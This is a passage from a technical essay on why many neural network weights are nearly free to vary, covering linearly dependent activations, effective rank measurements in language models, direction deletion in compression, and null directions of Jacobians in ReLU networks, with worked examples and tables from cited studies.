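Blank pixels are the clearest example of exact linear dependence. MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and 67 of those pixels are zero in every training image. If the first layer has 100 neurons, 6,700 of its 78,400 weights (8.5%) multiply only these pixels, so they can take any value without changing the network's output on the training set.

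The last hidden layer of an image classifier can approach a state known as neural collapse. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the activations for all images of one class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. At full collapse, a layer in a ten-class network would produce only ten different vectors on the training set, which span at most ten dimensions. If the layer has 512 neurons and feeds ten outputs, the 5,120 weights between them could then change in at least 502 × 10 = 5,020 independent directions without affecting the outputs on the training set. Training approaches full collapse without reaching it, so in practice the activations are only nearly dependent, and changes in these directions have a very small effect on the outputs.

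Something similar can happen much earlier in the network. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations and measured its accuracy. It reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 4 of 13 in a fully connected network, layer 7 of 19 in the convolutional network VGG-19, and layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34, which has skip connections. They call the remaining layers the tunnel. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank of the activations falls along the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. In ResNet-34 it stays higher and spikes at layer 29.

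Their rank is the number of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest, so it excludes any direction whose standard deviation is below about 3% of the strongest direction's. This tolerance is loose for a wide layer. A layer of width 1,000 could have a rank of ten while the other 990 directions, each just below the cutoff, together carry almost as much variance as the strongest direction.

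In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes during the first 75 training steps and stayed there, so the collapse isn't just a result of training for too long. Adding layers to the fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the useful early part. More classes made the tunnel shorter. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-34's tunnel began only at layer 29.

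In a fully connected network, the formula d′·(d − r) gives the number of free weights directly. A layer of 1,000 neurons with effective rank 10 would leave 99% of its outgoing weights nearly free, if the tolerance is acceptable. The fraction is smaller in a convolutional network, because a convolution applies the same weights to small patches at many positions. If the whole activation map spans ten dimensions, the patches at each position span up to ten, but these dimensions may differ between positions, so together they can span more than ten. The remaining directions also matter a great deal. Accuracy fell badly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers to their untrained weights, so a layer can have very low rank and still depend on its training.

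### Language models use most of their dimensions

A language model chooses among about 100,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), but its residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. The number of classes therefore doesn't usefully limit the rank, and one wouldn't expect a tunnel of the same kind. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) measured the effective rank of the residual stream across the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used 16 million tokens of SlimPajama, a large mixed corpus of English text and code. On average, the effective rank rises over the first fifth of the layers, stays steady for the next three fifths and falls in the last fifth. This final fall conflicts with the steady rise in *Time in the Residual Stream*, but that paper used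 different text because it studies how models represent short and long spans of time.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, they collected ten million activation vectors from SlimPajama, subtracted the mean, and computed an entropy-based effective rank from the singular values. The attention block's output had an effective rank of about 2,500, or 61% of the dimensions, while the MLP's output and the residual stream were both near 90%. The sample was large enough to give a stable estimate, since the effective rank of attention outputs averaged 2,523 across five separate samples of ten million tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

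The residual stream showed no sign of exact linear dependence. All 4,096 of its singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, a threshold roughly equal to the rounding error of bfloat16, a number format widely used for transformers. For attention outputs, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded the same threshold.

Linear dependences among activations free weights only when they occur in vectors that a weight matrix multiplies. These vectors are the normalised residual stream, the combined head outputs before the attention block's output matrix, and the activations inside the MLP. Attention outputs are not among them, because the model adds each attention output to the residual stream before the next block uses it, and the sum has nearly full rank. Wang and colleagues traced much of the low rank of attention outputs to the output matrix, which maps the head outputs into fewer directions. The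 matrix's inputs are therefore less degenerate than its outputs. Changing a weight so that the matrix wrote into one of the unused directions would change the residual stream and everything computed from it.

Their appendix gives the same measure for the middle layers of other models, and it complicates the picture:

| Model | Text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
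| Pythia-2.8B | SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| GPT-2 small | SlimPajama | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Code from GitHub | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B | SlimPajama | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

In the last two rows the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three, contrary to the paper's general claim that attention outputs do. On code alone this isn't very surprising, since narrower text should use fewer directions. The result for Qwen3-4B on mixed text is harder to explain that way. The entropy rank can't show whether the model's residual stream leaves many directions nearly unused or has a few directions with huge variance, which would lower the rank without reducing the variance of the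 others, as in the ten-direction example.

The activations inside the MLP, which the second matrix multiplies directly, have a long tail of weak directions. Jha and Reagen found that for LLaMA-type activations, the kth largest eigenvalue is typically roughly proportional to 1/k^1.2. For an exact power law with 3,072 directions, they calculate that the top tenth holds 87% of the variance and the bottom half about 3%. Widening the MLP mostly lengthens this tail. In their 250-million-parameter model, going from 768 to 6,144 activations raised the entropy rank almost in proportion, from 221 to 1,777. The participation ratio rose less, from 20 to 80, and erratically (it was 23 at a width of 4,608).

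Very low rank in a language model can also mean that training has failed, leaving a network that is highly degenerate but useless. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation step to after each block, the 250-million-parameter model trained normally at the narrowest width. At 2.67 and 4 times that width, nearly all the variance fell into one or two directions within a few thousand steps. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 27 at the narrowest width and over 1,400 at the wider ones. Normalising the MLP's weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to about 25.

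### Deleting the weakest directions

Compression research tests this more directly. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) shrinks a language model by removing the weakest principal components of its residual stream. The method first rotates the residual stream so that its axes are the principal components, and rotates the weight matrices to match. This doesn't change the model's outputs, because root-mean-square normalisation only divides a vector by its length, which a rotation preserves. For models with layer normalisation, the method first folds the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring matrices. It then deletes the axes for the weakest components, along with all the weights that read from or write to them.

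Deleting a direction u sets the column Wu to zero in every matrix W that takes the layer's activations as input. If u is a weak direction, this is one of the weight changes that are supposed to have little effect on the loss. The change is fairly large, since every weight in the column goes to zero, so if the loss hardly changes, the column was nearly free to vary.

Ashkboos and colleagues chose the components using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested on held-out text from the same collection. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, repeated the procedure on newer models with 128 such sequences. The logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities is the rise in loss, in nats per token:

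| Model | Perplexity, intact | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | Rise in loss at 10% | Rise in loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 9.33 | 9.43 | 9.68 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.60 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.89 | 7.24 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 13.73 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 19.13 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 21.53 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

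The first three rows are from Ashkboos and colleagues and the last three from Moriello and colleagues. Removing a quarter of the directions barely affects OPT-66B, the largest model here from Meta's older OPT family. Removing a tenth from Llama-3.1-8B does about seven times as much damage. The smaller calibration sample explains little of this difference, because Moriello and colleagues also reran Llama-2-7B and got 7.50 at 25%, close to the original 7.24. A plausible guess is that Llama 3.1's weak directions carry more useful information because Meta trained it on several times as much text as Llama 2. But newer models aren't always more sensitive to removing directions. Qwen3-1.7B is affected much less than the Llama models of the same period, and *DOTResize* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 is remarkably robust to removing a fifth of its directions.

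The test is an inexact measure of free weights. It can overstate the harm from removing directions, because it removes them from every layer at once and errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers. Refitting some of the remaining weights can recover some of the lost performance. Moriello and colleagues developed a variant that chooses the components to suit several amounts of deletion. After this variant removed 35% of Llama-3.2-1B's directions, adjusting the value matrices in the attention blocks lowered the model's perplexity from 29.9 to 24.8, though the same adjustment made Qwen3-1.7B worse. The test can also understate the change in behaviour, because it measures only the average loss.

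Other researchers apply the same idea inside the blocks. *IntraSlice* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.12 to 6.61 at 30% sparsity. This is a 0.26-nat increase in loss, compared with 0.40 when SliceGPT removes 30% of the residual directions. Both increases are well above zero, but the starting perplexities and the ways of cutting differ, so the comparison is only rough evidence that removing directions inside the blocks raises the loss less.

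### Why weak directions can still matter

In some models, the variance of activations along a direction is a poor guide to that direction's importance. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest principal components of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer and measured how many were needed to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions, while MLP outputs needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%, more than the effective ranks of those two would suggest. These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Zeroing the residual stream increases the loss far more than zeroing one attention block's output, so the remaining 1% is a larger allowance, yet the residual stream still needed nearly every direction.

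Ashkboos and colleagues ran into the same problem when they deleted the same share of variance in each layer, rather than the same number of directions, while keeping the total near 25%. This should help if variance measures importance. Perplexity improved from 9.75 to 9.63 for OPT-66B but worsened from 6.84 to 7.63 for Llama-2-7B.

One explanation for full rank is that a network may store more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. The directions can overlap without much interference if only a few features are active at once. Apollo Research described superposition as one of two pictures of how networks represent features, and based its own method on the other, in which there are no more features than dimensions. Superposition should produce activations with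 full rank. For example, if three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and each is active alone with strength 1 on 1% of inputs, the Gram matrix is 0.015 times the identity, so the activations use both dimensions equally.

A rare feature's direction can be weak on average but matter a lot on a few inputs. Suppose a direction is active on one token in 10,000, with strength 5. Its mean square is 25/10,000 = 0.0025, so it counts as free under the rule of thumb at ε = 0.01. But if a weight on that direction moves by 1, the preactivation changes by 5 on those tokens, which could easily reverse a prediction. Because the behavioural loss is an average, a large change on a few tokens can produce the same loss as a small change on all of them.

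Many features can share a subspace, so superposition doesn't require a network to use every dimension. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. These autoencoders approximate each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With a million features and the usual random starting directions, 87% of the features never became active. Starting the features within the 768 strongest of the 4,096 directions, and changing the optimiser, reduced this to under 1% and improved reconstruction. The result is consistent with a model that packs a great many features into part of the space, although a dictionary feature isn't necessarily something the model uses.

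Lombardo and colleagues cite evidence that a linear map using 3% to 10% of the residual stream's dimensions can predict the model's next token as well as a map using all of them, but warn that this doesn't make the activations low-rank. Later layers also use the other dimensions, so the weights that act on those dimensions aren't free to vary.

### The share of weights freed in one model

OPT-66B, the most favourable case in the table of deletions, allows a rough estimate. Let D be the width of its residual stream. In each block, the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix take the residual stream as input. The first three have D² weights each, and the MLP matrix has 4D² because OPT's MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 7D² weights. The attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix take other activations as input and have 5D² weights between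 them, so the block has 12D² in total.

If a tenth of the residual directions count as unused, the free weights are a tenth of 7D², and their share of the block is

0.7D² / 12D² ≈ 5.8%.

With D = 9,216 and 64 blocks, this is about 3.8 billion weights. SliceGPT also deletes 0.5D² weights per block that write to the removed directions, but linear dependence doesn't free those weights. They become irrelevant only because their outputs are no longer used. It removes about 922 directions from each layer, and layer normalisation accounts for exactly one of them, so nearly all of the estimate comes from what the model learned and the text it received.

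The loss rises by ln(9.43/9.33) ≈ 0.011 nats per token. This is close to the 0.01-nat tolerance that Scherlis and Belrose used for KL divergence, although the rise in loss can understate how much the predictions change. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose matrices have somewhat different proportions, the same calculation gives 6.5% of the weights in each block, but the loss rises by 0.25 nats, 24 times as much. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, its share would presumably be well under 6.5%.

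## How low-rank Jacobians free weights

The first-order change in the outputs, J(x) ΔW f(x), can also be zero because of its left-hand factor. This happens when the rest of the network ignores some direction in the preactivations. Call a vector u a null direction if J(x)u = 0 on every input in the dataset. Take any row vector vᵀ with one entry per activation, and change the weights by ΔW = t·u vᵀ. Then

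J(x) ΔW f(x) = t · (J(x)u) · (v·f(x)) = 0,

whatever the activations are. If the earlier layer has d activations, there are d independent choices of v, so one null direction gives the Hessian d zero eigenvalues, and k independent null directions give it k·d. (The constant activation that carries the biases counts as one of the d.) The count mirrors the one for activations, where each dependence frees one direction per neuron in the next layer.

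The matrix that reveals null directions is the Gram matrix of the Jacobians,

K = (1/n) Σ_x J(x)ᵀ J(x).

As with the Gram matrix G of the activations, the directions we are looking for are the eigenvectors of K with eigenvalue zero. A layer with d′ preactivations whose matrix K has rank s therefore gives the Hessian d·(d′ − s) zero eigenvalues. In the eigenbasis of K, the corresponding weights are whole rows uᵀW, one for each eigenvector u with eigenvalue zero.

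Small eigenvalues of K free weights in the same way as small eigenvalues of G. Let τ be the root-mean-square size of J(x)u, and σ the root-mean-square size of the activations along v. If J(x)u and the activations along v vary independently over the data, changing the weight that connects v to u by δ changes the outputs by about δστ. This stays within the noise scale as long as |δ| < √ε/(στ). At ε = 0.0001, a weight with σ = τ = 0.1 can move by about 1, even though σ and τ are both above √ε = 0.01. The estimate assumes that J(x) stays the same as the weight moves, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

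### Two neurons that matter only through their sum

Suppose a later layer depends on p₁ and p₂ only through p₁ + p₂. Then u = (1, −1) is a null direction, and whatever one adds to the first neuron's incoming weights, one can subtract from the second's. For example, let the output be ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂), with incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let both neurons be on for the whole dataset. Adding t to the first weight of the first neuron and subtracting t from the first weight of the second gives:

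| Activations | Preactivations at t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 3 | Output at t = 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 7) | (5, 6) | (7, 4) | 11, 11, 11 |
| (3, 1) | (7, 6) | (10, 3) | (16, −3) | 13, 13, 16 |

At t = 1, both preactivations have changed on both inputs, but the outputs are the same. At t = 3, the second neuron has switched off on the second input, so the changes no longer cancel. On these two inputs, the outputs stay the same for t between −7/3 and 2.

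Weight changes permitted by a low-rank Jacobian alter the next layer's input, so the outputs stay the same only if the rest of the network is insensitive to the difference. Linearly dependent activations, by contrast, allow weight changes that leave that input, and therefore the outputs, exactly the same. J(x) also depends on W, unlike the activations f(x), because it is the derivative at the current preactivations. Moving the weights can therefore eliminate the null direction.

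### Zero curvature without freedom

The simplest case where the Hessian's rank gives the wrong effective parameter count has one weight. Let the output be (wx)², with w = 0. Its derivative with respect to the preactivation p = wx is 2p, which is zero on every input, so the Hessian has rank 0. But the behavioural loss is w⁴ times the average of x⁴. A quartic loss has a learning coefficient of 1/4, so the effective parameter count is 1/2, not 0.

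With d inputs and output (w·x)², the loss at w = 0 is the average of (w·x)⁴. If the data span all d dimensions, the volume of the region with loss below ε is proportional to ε^(d/4), because doubling w multiplies the loss by 16. All d eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero, but there are still d/2 effective parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that terms above second order can change the loss along directions with zero Hessian eigenvalues, so a null direction of the Jacobians may not yield d full degrees of freedom.

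If the network is a smooth function of its weights, these terms can take away at most half of the freedom. Let the Hessian have rank r, with N parameters in total. Along the N − r flat directions, the outputs change at second order or more slowly. Moving the weights by about ε^(1/4) in those directions and by about √ε in the others therefore changes the outputs by no more than about √ε. This region of weights has a volume of order ε^(r/2 + (N − r)/4), so the effective parameter count is at most r + (N − r)/2. The count is also at least r, so each zero eigenvalue lowers it by between a half and one on average. The example (wx)² gives the smallest reduction, a half, while (wx)³ leaves only a third of a parameter.

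The result also depends on the weight's value, w₀. If w₀ is not zero, a change of δ moves the output by (2w₀δ + δ²)x², the loss is quadratic near w₀, and the weight counts as one full parameter. When w₀ is small, the quadratic behavior is visible only at a fine noise scale. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose the local version of the coefficient as a complexity measure for neural networks. Unlike the Hessian's rank, it counts the quartic direction as half a parameter.

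### In ReLU networks, the freedom is exact until a neuron switches

ReLU networks mostly avoid this problem. As long as every neuron stays on for the same inputs, the network is linear in any one layer's preactivations, and those preactivations are linear in that layer's weights. So if a change to the layer has no first-order effect, it has no effect at all until some neuron switches on or off. On a finite dataset with no preactivation exactly at zero, small enough weight changes don't switch any neuron. All k·d directions can vary together within this range because they belong to the same layer. At a fine enough noise scale, they lower the effective parameter count by the full k·d.

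When several layers change at once, their weights multiply each other, so a first-order argument is no longer enough to show which changes leave the outputs the same. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) covers this case. When the neurons' states are fixed and the output layer is linear, the outputs are a polynomial in the weights in which no weight appears squared. The paper proves that for almost all weights, the nearby settings with the same outputs on the dataset form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the rank of the derivative of the outputs with respect to all of them. Every zero eigenvalue of the behavioural Hessian then corresponds to a direction in which the weights can move along this surface without changing those outputs.

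"Almost all" leaves out cases such as y = a·b·x with both weights at zero. Random weights never land there, but weight decay, a common training method that pulls weights towards zero, can drive both factors of an unused product to zero.

In their smallest example, the network computes b·ReLU(ax + c) + e on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If c and 2a + c are both negative, the neuron is off on all three inputs, and a and c can vary freely within this wedge-shaped region. The weight b is also free because the neuron's activation is zero, so only e affects the outputs and the rank is 1. Once a and c cross the border of the wedge, the neuron comes on for at least one input and the rank rises to 2 or 3, depending on how many inputs turn it on.

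Inputs exactly at a kink need separate treatment. For example, with ReLU(wx) at w = 0 and the inputs 1 and −1, any change in w turns the neuron on for one of the two inputs. The behavioural loss is therefore w²/2, and the effective parameter count is 1. But software usually assigns ReLU a derivative of zero at zero, so an automatic calculation gives J = 0 and wrongly indicates a flat direction.

### One input at a time or all inputs together

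A Jacobian can have low rank on every input without freeing any weights by this mechanism. If a network has one output, J(x) is a single row, so its rank on one input (the per-input rank) is at most 1. A layer of 100 neurons then has at least 99 null directions on each input, but these can differ from input to input. The mechanism depends instead on the pooled rank, which is the rank of all the Jacobians stacked together and equals the rank of K. If J is (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another, the per-input rank is 1 but the pooled rank is 2, so no direction is null on both inputs.

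In a network with one output, each input contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 to the behavioural Hessian of the whole network, so n inputs give it a rank of at most n. A network with more parameters than inputs must therefore have flat directions. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that this can't be the main reason trained networks are flat. The large group of near-zero eigenvalues persists when the inputs far outnumber the parameters, and even when the Hessian is averaged over the whole data distribution. Arjevani instead traces these eigenvalues to a nearby, highly symmetric network whose Hessian has a large exact null space, and finds similar structure in the Hessians of single layers. This suggests that much of the flatness comes from something the inputs have in common, though not necessarily from null directions of the Jacobians.

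Null directions that differ between inputs can still free a weight direction if a single weight change ΔW maps every activation f(x) to a null direction of J(x). Suppose root-mean-square normalisation acts directly on p(x). Ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, multiplying p(x) by any positive number has no effect on what follows, so J(x)p(x) = 0. The null direction p(x) varies with the input, and the pooled rank may be full. But since p(x) = W f(x), choosing ΔW = W gives J(x)ΔW f(x) = 0 on every input. This frees one direction for the whole matrix, the overall scale of W, whereas a null direction shared by all inputs would free d directions.

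### Whether a rank drop carries back to earlier layers

By the chain rule, the Jacobian from an early layer to the outputs is a product of the Jacobians of the steps in between. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that if the Gram matrix of the Jacobians between two later layers loses rank, the Gram matrix for every earlier layer must too, which would give each of those layers d more zero eigenvalues. One narrow step near the end of a network would therefore free weights in every earlier layer.

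For a single input the reasoning is sound, because a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. (It still takes an early layer wide enough to lose rank. If a later step between two layers of width 10 has rank 9, an early layer of 5 neurons may keep its full rank of 5.) But a Gram matrix pools all the inputs, and there the claim can fail. Consider the output

y = ReLU(p₁) − ReLU(p₂).

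The derivatives of y with respect to the two activations are (1, −1) on every input, so their pooled rank is 1. Raising both activations equally doesn't change y, so (1, 1) is a null direction. Now take two inputs with preactivations (2, 5) and (3, −1). The derivatives with respect to the preactivations are (1, −1) on the first input and (1, 0) on the second, where the second neuron is off. These are linearly independent, so the pooled rank is 2 and no null direction remains. For example, adding 0.5 to both preactivations leaves the first output at −3 but raises the second from 3 to 3.5.

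For a null direction to carry back, the same change u in the earlier preactivations must produce only null changes later on, for every input. On the second input above, no small change in the preactivations can raise both activations, because one neuron is off. The claim holds in some important cases. If the intervening step is the same invertible linear map on every input, each later null direction has exactly one earlier counterpart. A null direction consisting of a single neuron also carries back through that neuron's ReLU, because the preactivation affects later steps only through the activation. If the first step after a layer sends u to zero on every input, no later step can restore it.

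### Where null directions come from

The number of outputs limits the rank most clearly in a deep linear network, where J(x) is the same for every input and the per-input and pooled ranks agree. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) shows that each layer's block of the Hessian in such a network is a product of a backward factor, made from the Jacobian, and a forward factor, made from the activations. The rank of the block is the product of the factors' ranks. If a 100-by-100 weight matrix receives activations of rank 100 in a network with ten outputs, its block has rank at most 10 × 100 = 1,000, so at least 9,000 of its 10,000 eigenvalues are zero.

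For the whole linear network, they derive a rank of

q(r + m − q),

where r is the rank of the inputs, m is the number of outputs and q is the smallest of r, m and the hidden widths. This formula assumes that every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. It is also the number of independent parameters in an m-by-r matrix of rank q, which is all that such a network can compute. With r = 100, m = 10 and wide hidden layers, the rank is 1,000. Narrowing one hidden layer to five neurons lowers it to 525. This freedom is generic, because it exists for all such weights.

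ReLUs weaken the limit. If the Jacobians with respect to a layer's activations have pooled rank ρ, and the layer shows c different combinations of on and off neurons over the data, the pooled rank with respect to its preactivations can be as high as ρ·c, though never higher than the width. For the last hidden layer of a network with one linear output, this pooled rank is exactly the rank of a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron with a nonzero outgoing weight, where each entry is 1 if the neuron is on for that input and 0 if it is off. A single output therefore leaves many null directions only if the neurons' on-off behaviour is redundant.

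Singh and colleagues could prove only a much weaker bound for nonlinear networks. For one hidden layer of M active ReLU neurons, under mild conditions on the data, the rank is at most rM + Mm − M. With 64 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and ten outputs, this allows a rank of 2,190 out of 2,220 weights, so it guarantees only the 30 degenerate directions that come from rescaling. The linear formula would give a rank of 640. In their experiments with small tanh and ReLU networks, the linear formula still estimated the number of non-negligible eigenvalues well. Many of the remaining eigenvalues were tiny but not zero, so a strict rank count would miss nearly all of this redundancy.

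A direction can also have no effect on the network's output because nothing uses it. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its row of W is free. The row is also free if the neuron is off on the whole dataset, provided it stays off. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe a neuron that is off for every possible input. It lies beyond the first hidden layer, and its incoming weights and bias are all negative. The activations it receives are never negative, so it never turns on, even after small changes to its weights.

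Some null directions come from the architecture alone. A classifier usually turns its final scores, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output doesn't change if the same number is added to every logit. If the probabilities count as the network's outputs, the all-ones vector is therefore a null direction for every input and every setting of the weights. Adding the same row vector to every row of the last weight matrix then leaves the outputs unchanged, however large the vector's entries are. In a language model whose last matrix acts on 4,096 activations and isn't also used as the input embedding, this frees 4,096 directions in weight space. If the behavioural loss compares logits instead, these changes to the weights count as changes in behaviour.

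Layer normalisation has the same effect inside a transformer. In GPT-2 small, everything that reads the residual stream first subtracts the mean of its coordinates, so adding the same number to all 768 coordinates doesn't change the network's output. The second matrix of each MLP, which maps 3,072 activations into the stream, therefore has 3,072 free directions. The first matrix, which reads from the stream, also has 3,072, because subtracting the mean makes its inputs linearly dependent.

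### Later ReLUs that erase earlier distinctions

A later layer can also discard part of what an earlier layer computes, which Grigsby and colleagues list as one way hidden symmetries arise. For example, an early layer may divide the inputs into several regions and treat each differently, while a later ReLU outputs zero on all of them. Any parameter that affects only those regions can then vary slightly without changing the output. The later neuron need not be dead, since it may be active on other inputs.

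A network with one input shows the effect. Let the first layer have preactivations p₁ = x and p₂ = x − 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂) − 3).

The first-layer neurons switch on at x = 0 and x = 1, but the output neuron stays off until x = 2, so the network computes ReLU(2x − 4). When the output neuron is on, both first-layer neurons are on and the derivatives are (1, 1); otherwise they are (0, 0). The direction (1, −1) is null on every input, although the two neurons behave differently between 0 and 1. Changing the preactivations to 1.2x and 0.8x − 1 moves the second neuron's switching point to 1.25 but leaves the output the same for every x. At x = 3, for example, the output is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 before the change and 3.6 + 1.4 − 3 = 2 after it. The biases can also change by equal and opposite amounts, so there are two free directions, one for x and one for the constant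 activation.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove when an early switching boundary can move like this. Their theorem covers networks with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two neurons in the first hidden layer, except those whose weights have accidental alignments or cancellations. If any second-layer neuron is on somewhere along a first-layer neuron's boundary, every other network of the same architecture that the theorem covers and that computes the same function must also have that boundary. A first-layer boundary can therefore move only if every second-layer neuron is off, or exactly at its threshold, along the boundary's whole length.

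Examining neighbouring layers doesn't always uncover such freedom. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all the weights to that extent. The Jacobian to the final outputs depends on all the later layers, so it can reveal redundancy that a layer-by-layer check would miss.

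*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that every deep ReLU architecture with layers at least two neurons wide has weights at which rescaling accounts for all the free directions, if one considers every possible input. None of these architectures therefore makes this kind of redundancy unavoidable, but this result does not establish how often other weights have more freedom. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that greater depth makes individual neurons' activity more variable, which makes dead neurons and erased distinctions more likely. A null direction frees one weight direction for each activation in the previous layer, so erased distinctions can also produce shortfalls in multiples of that layer's width.

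## How low the rank of Jacobians is in trained networks

In 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the training loss with respect to all the weights in small networks. Most of the eigenvalues were near zero, and a few were much larger. This spectrum doesn't show why the loss is flat in most directions, because linearly dependent activations, null directions of the Jacobians and the architecture all produce zero eigenvalues. In Kühn and Rosenow's linear comparison model, the architecture accounted for 93% of the flat directions.

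Confident predictions also flatten the training loss. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss along the difference between the two logits is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at q = 0.999. The Hessian can therefore have tiny eigenvalues along weight directions that still change the logits substantially, so null directions have to be identified from the Jacobians themselves.

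### Language models on a single input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) measured something close to the per-input rank in models with up to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, Golden computed one matrix per input token, relating that token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so its rank could be as high as 3,072.

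The singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, fell off very steeply in every model. Golden summarises them by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank fell steadily to between about 1 and 3 as the map took in more layers. But a low stable rank doesn't imply null directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 199/100 = 1.99 and an exact rank of 100.

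Golden's matrices also differ from ordinary Jacobians. Golden holds some nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the prompt, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step, and differentiates only the rest. Multiplying these "detached" Jacobians by the input embeddings and summing the results reproduces the model's output vector, with an error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. But these Jacobians don't show how the output responds to a small change in the input, because that change would also alter the parts Golden holds fixed.

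The true and detached Jacobians can have different null directions. The Swish function, which many language models use in their MLPs, multiplies a number z by a gate s(z) between 0 and 1. With the gate fixed, as in the detached Jacobian, the slope is s(z), which is about 0.22 at z = −1.28, where the true slope is zero. The difference is clearer in root-mean-square normalisation, where the input is a null direction of the true Jacobian but can't be one of the detached Jacobian, because the detached Jacobian has to map the input to the output.

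### Ten inputs that use ten directions

The Jacobian can have rank exactly 1 on every input even when no direction is null across the whole dataset. Suppose a layer has ten preactivations, the network has one output, and the dataset has ten inputs. On the first input the output depends only on p₁, on the second only on p₂, and so on. Each Jacobian is then a row with a single 1 and nine zeros.

| Inputs in the dataset | Rank on each input | Pooled rank | Shared null directions | Rank of the average Jacobian |
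|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| First two | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| All ten | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

With all ten inputs, the Gram matrix K of the Jacobians is the identity divided by 10, so it has full rank. (Ten inputs are too few to determine all the layer's weights, but the remaining freedom doesn't come from null directions.) A language model could work the same way, with each prompt depending on a few directions that differ from prompt to prompt. Golden's spectra can't rule this out, since each describes a single prompt.

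Averaging the Jacobians can give a much lower rank than pooling them, as the last column shows. The average of the ten rows is (0.1, …, 0.1), which has rank 1. The average can't have a higher rank than the pooled Jacobians, because any direction that is null on every input is also null for the average.

When there are many directions, the pooled Jacobians can have full rank even though every direction looks weak on average. If 4,096 directions each matter on 1/4,096 of the inputs, with a derivative of 1 there, the root-mean-square sensitivity along each is only 1/64. At ε = 0.0001 and with activations of typical size 1, a single weight can then move by 0.64, according to the earlier estimate √ε/(στ).

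### From one block to the whole stack

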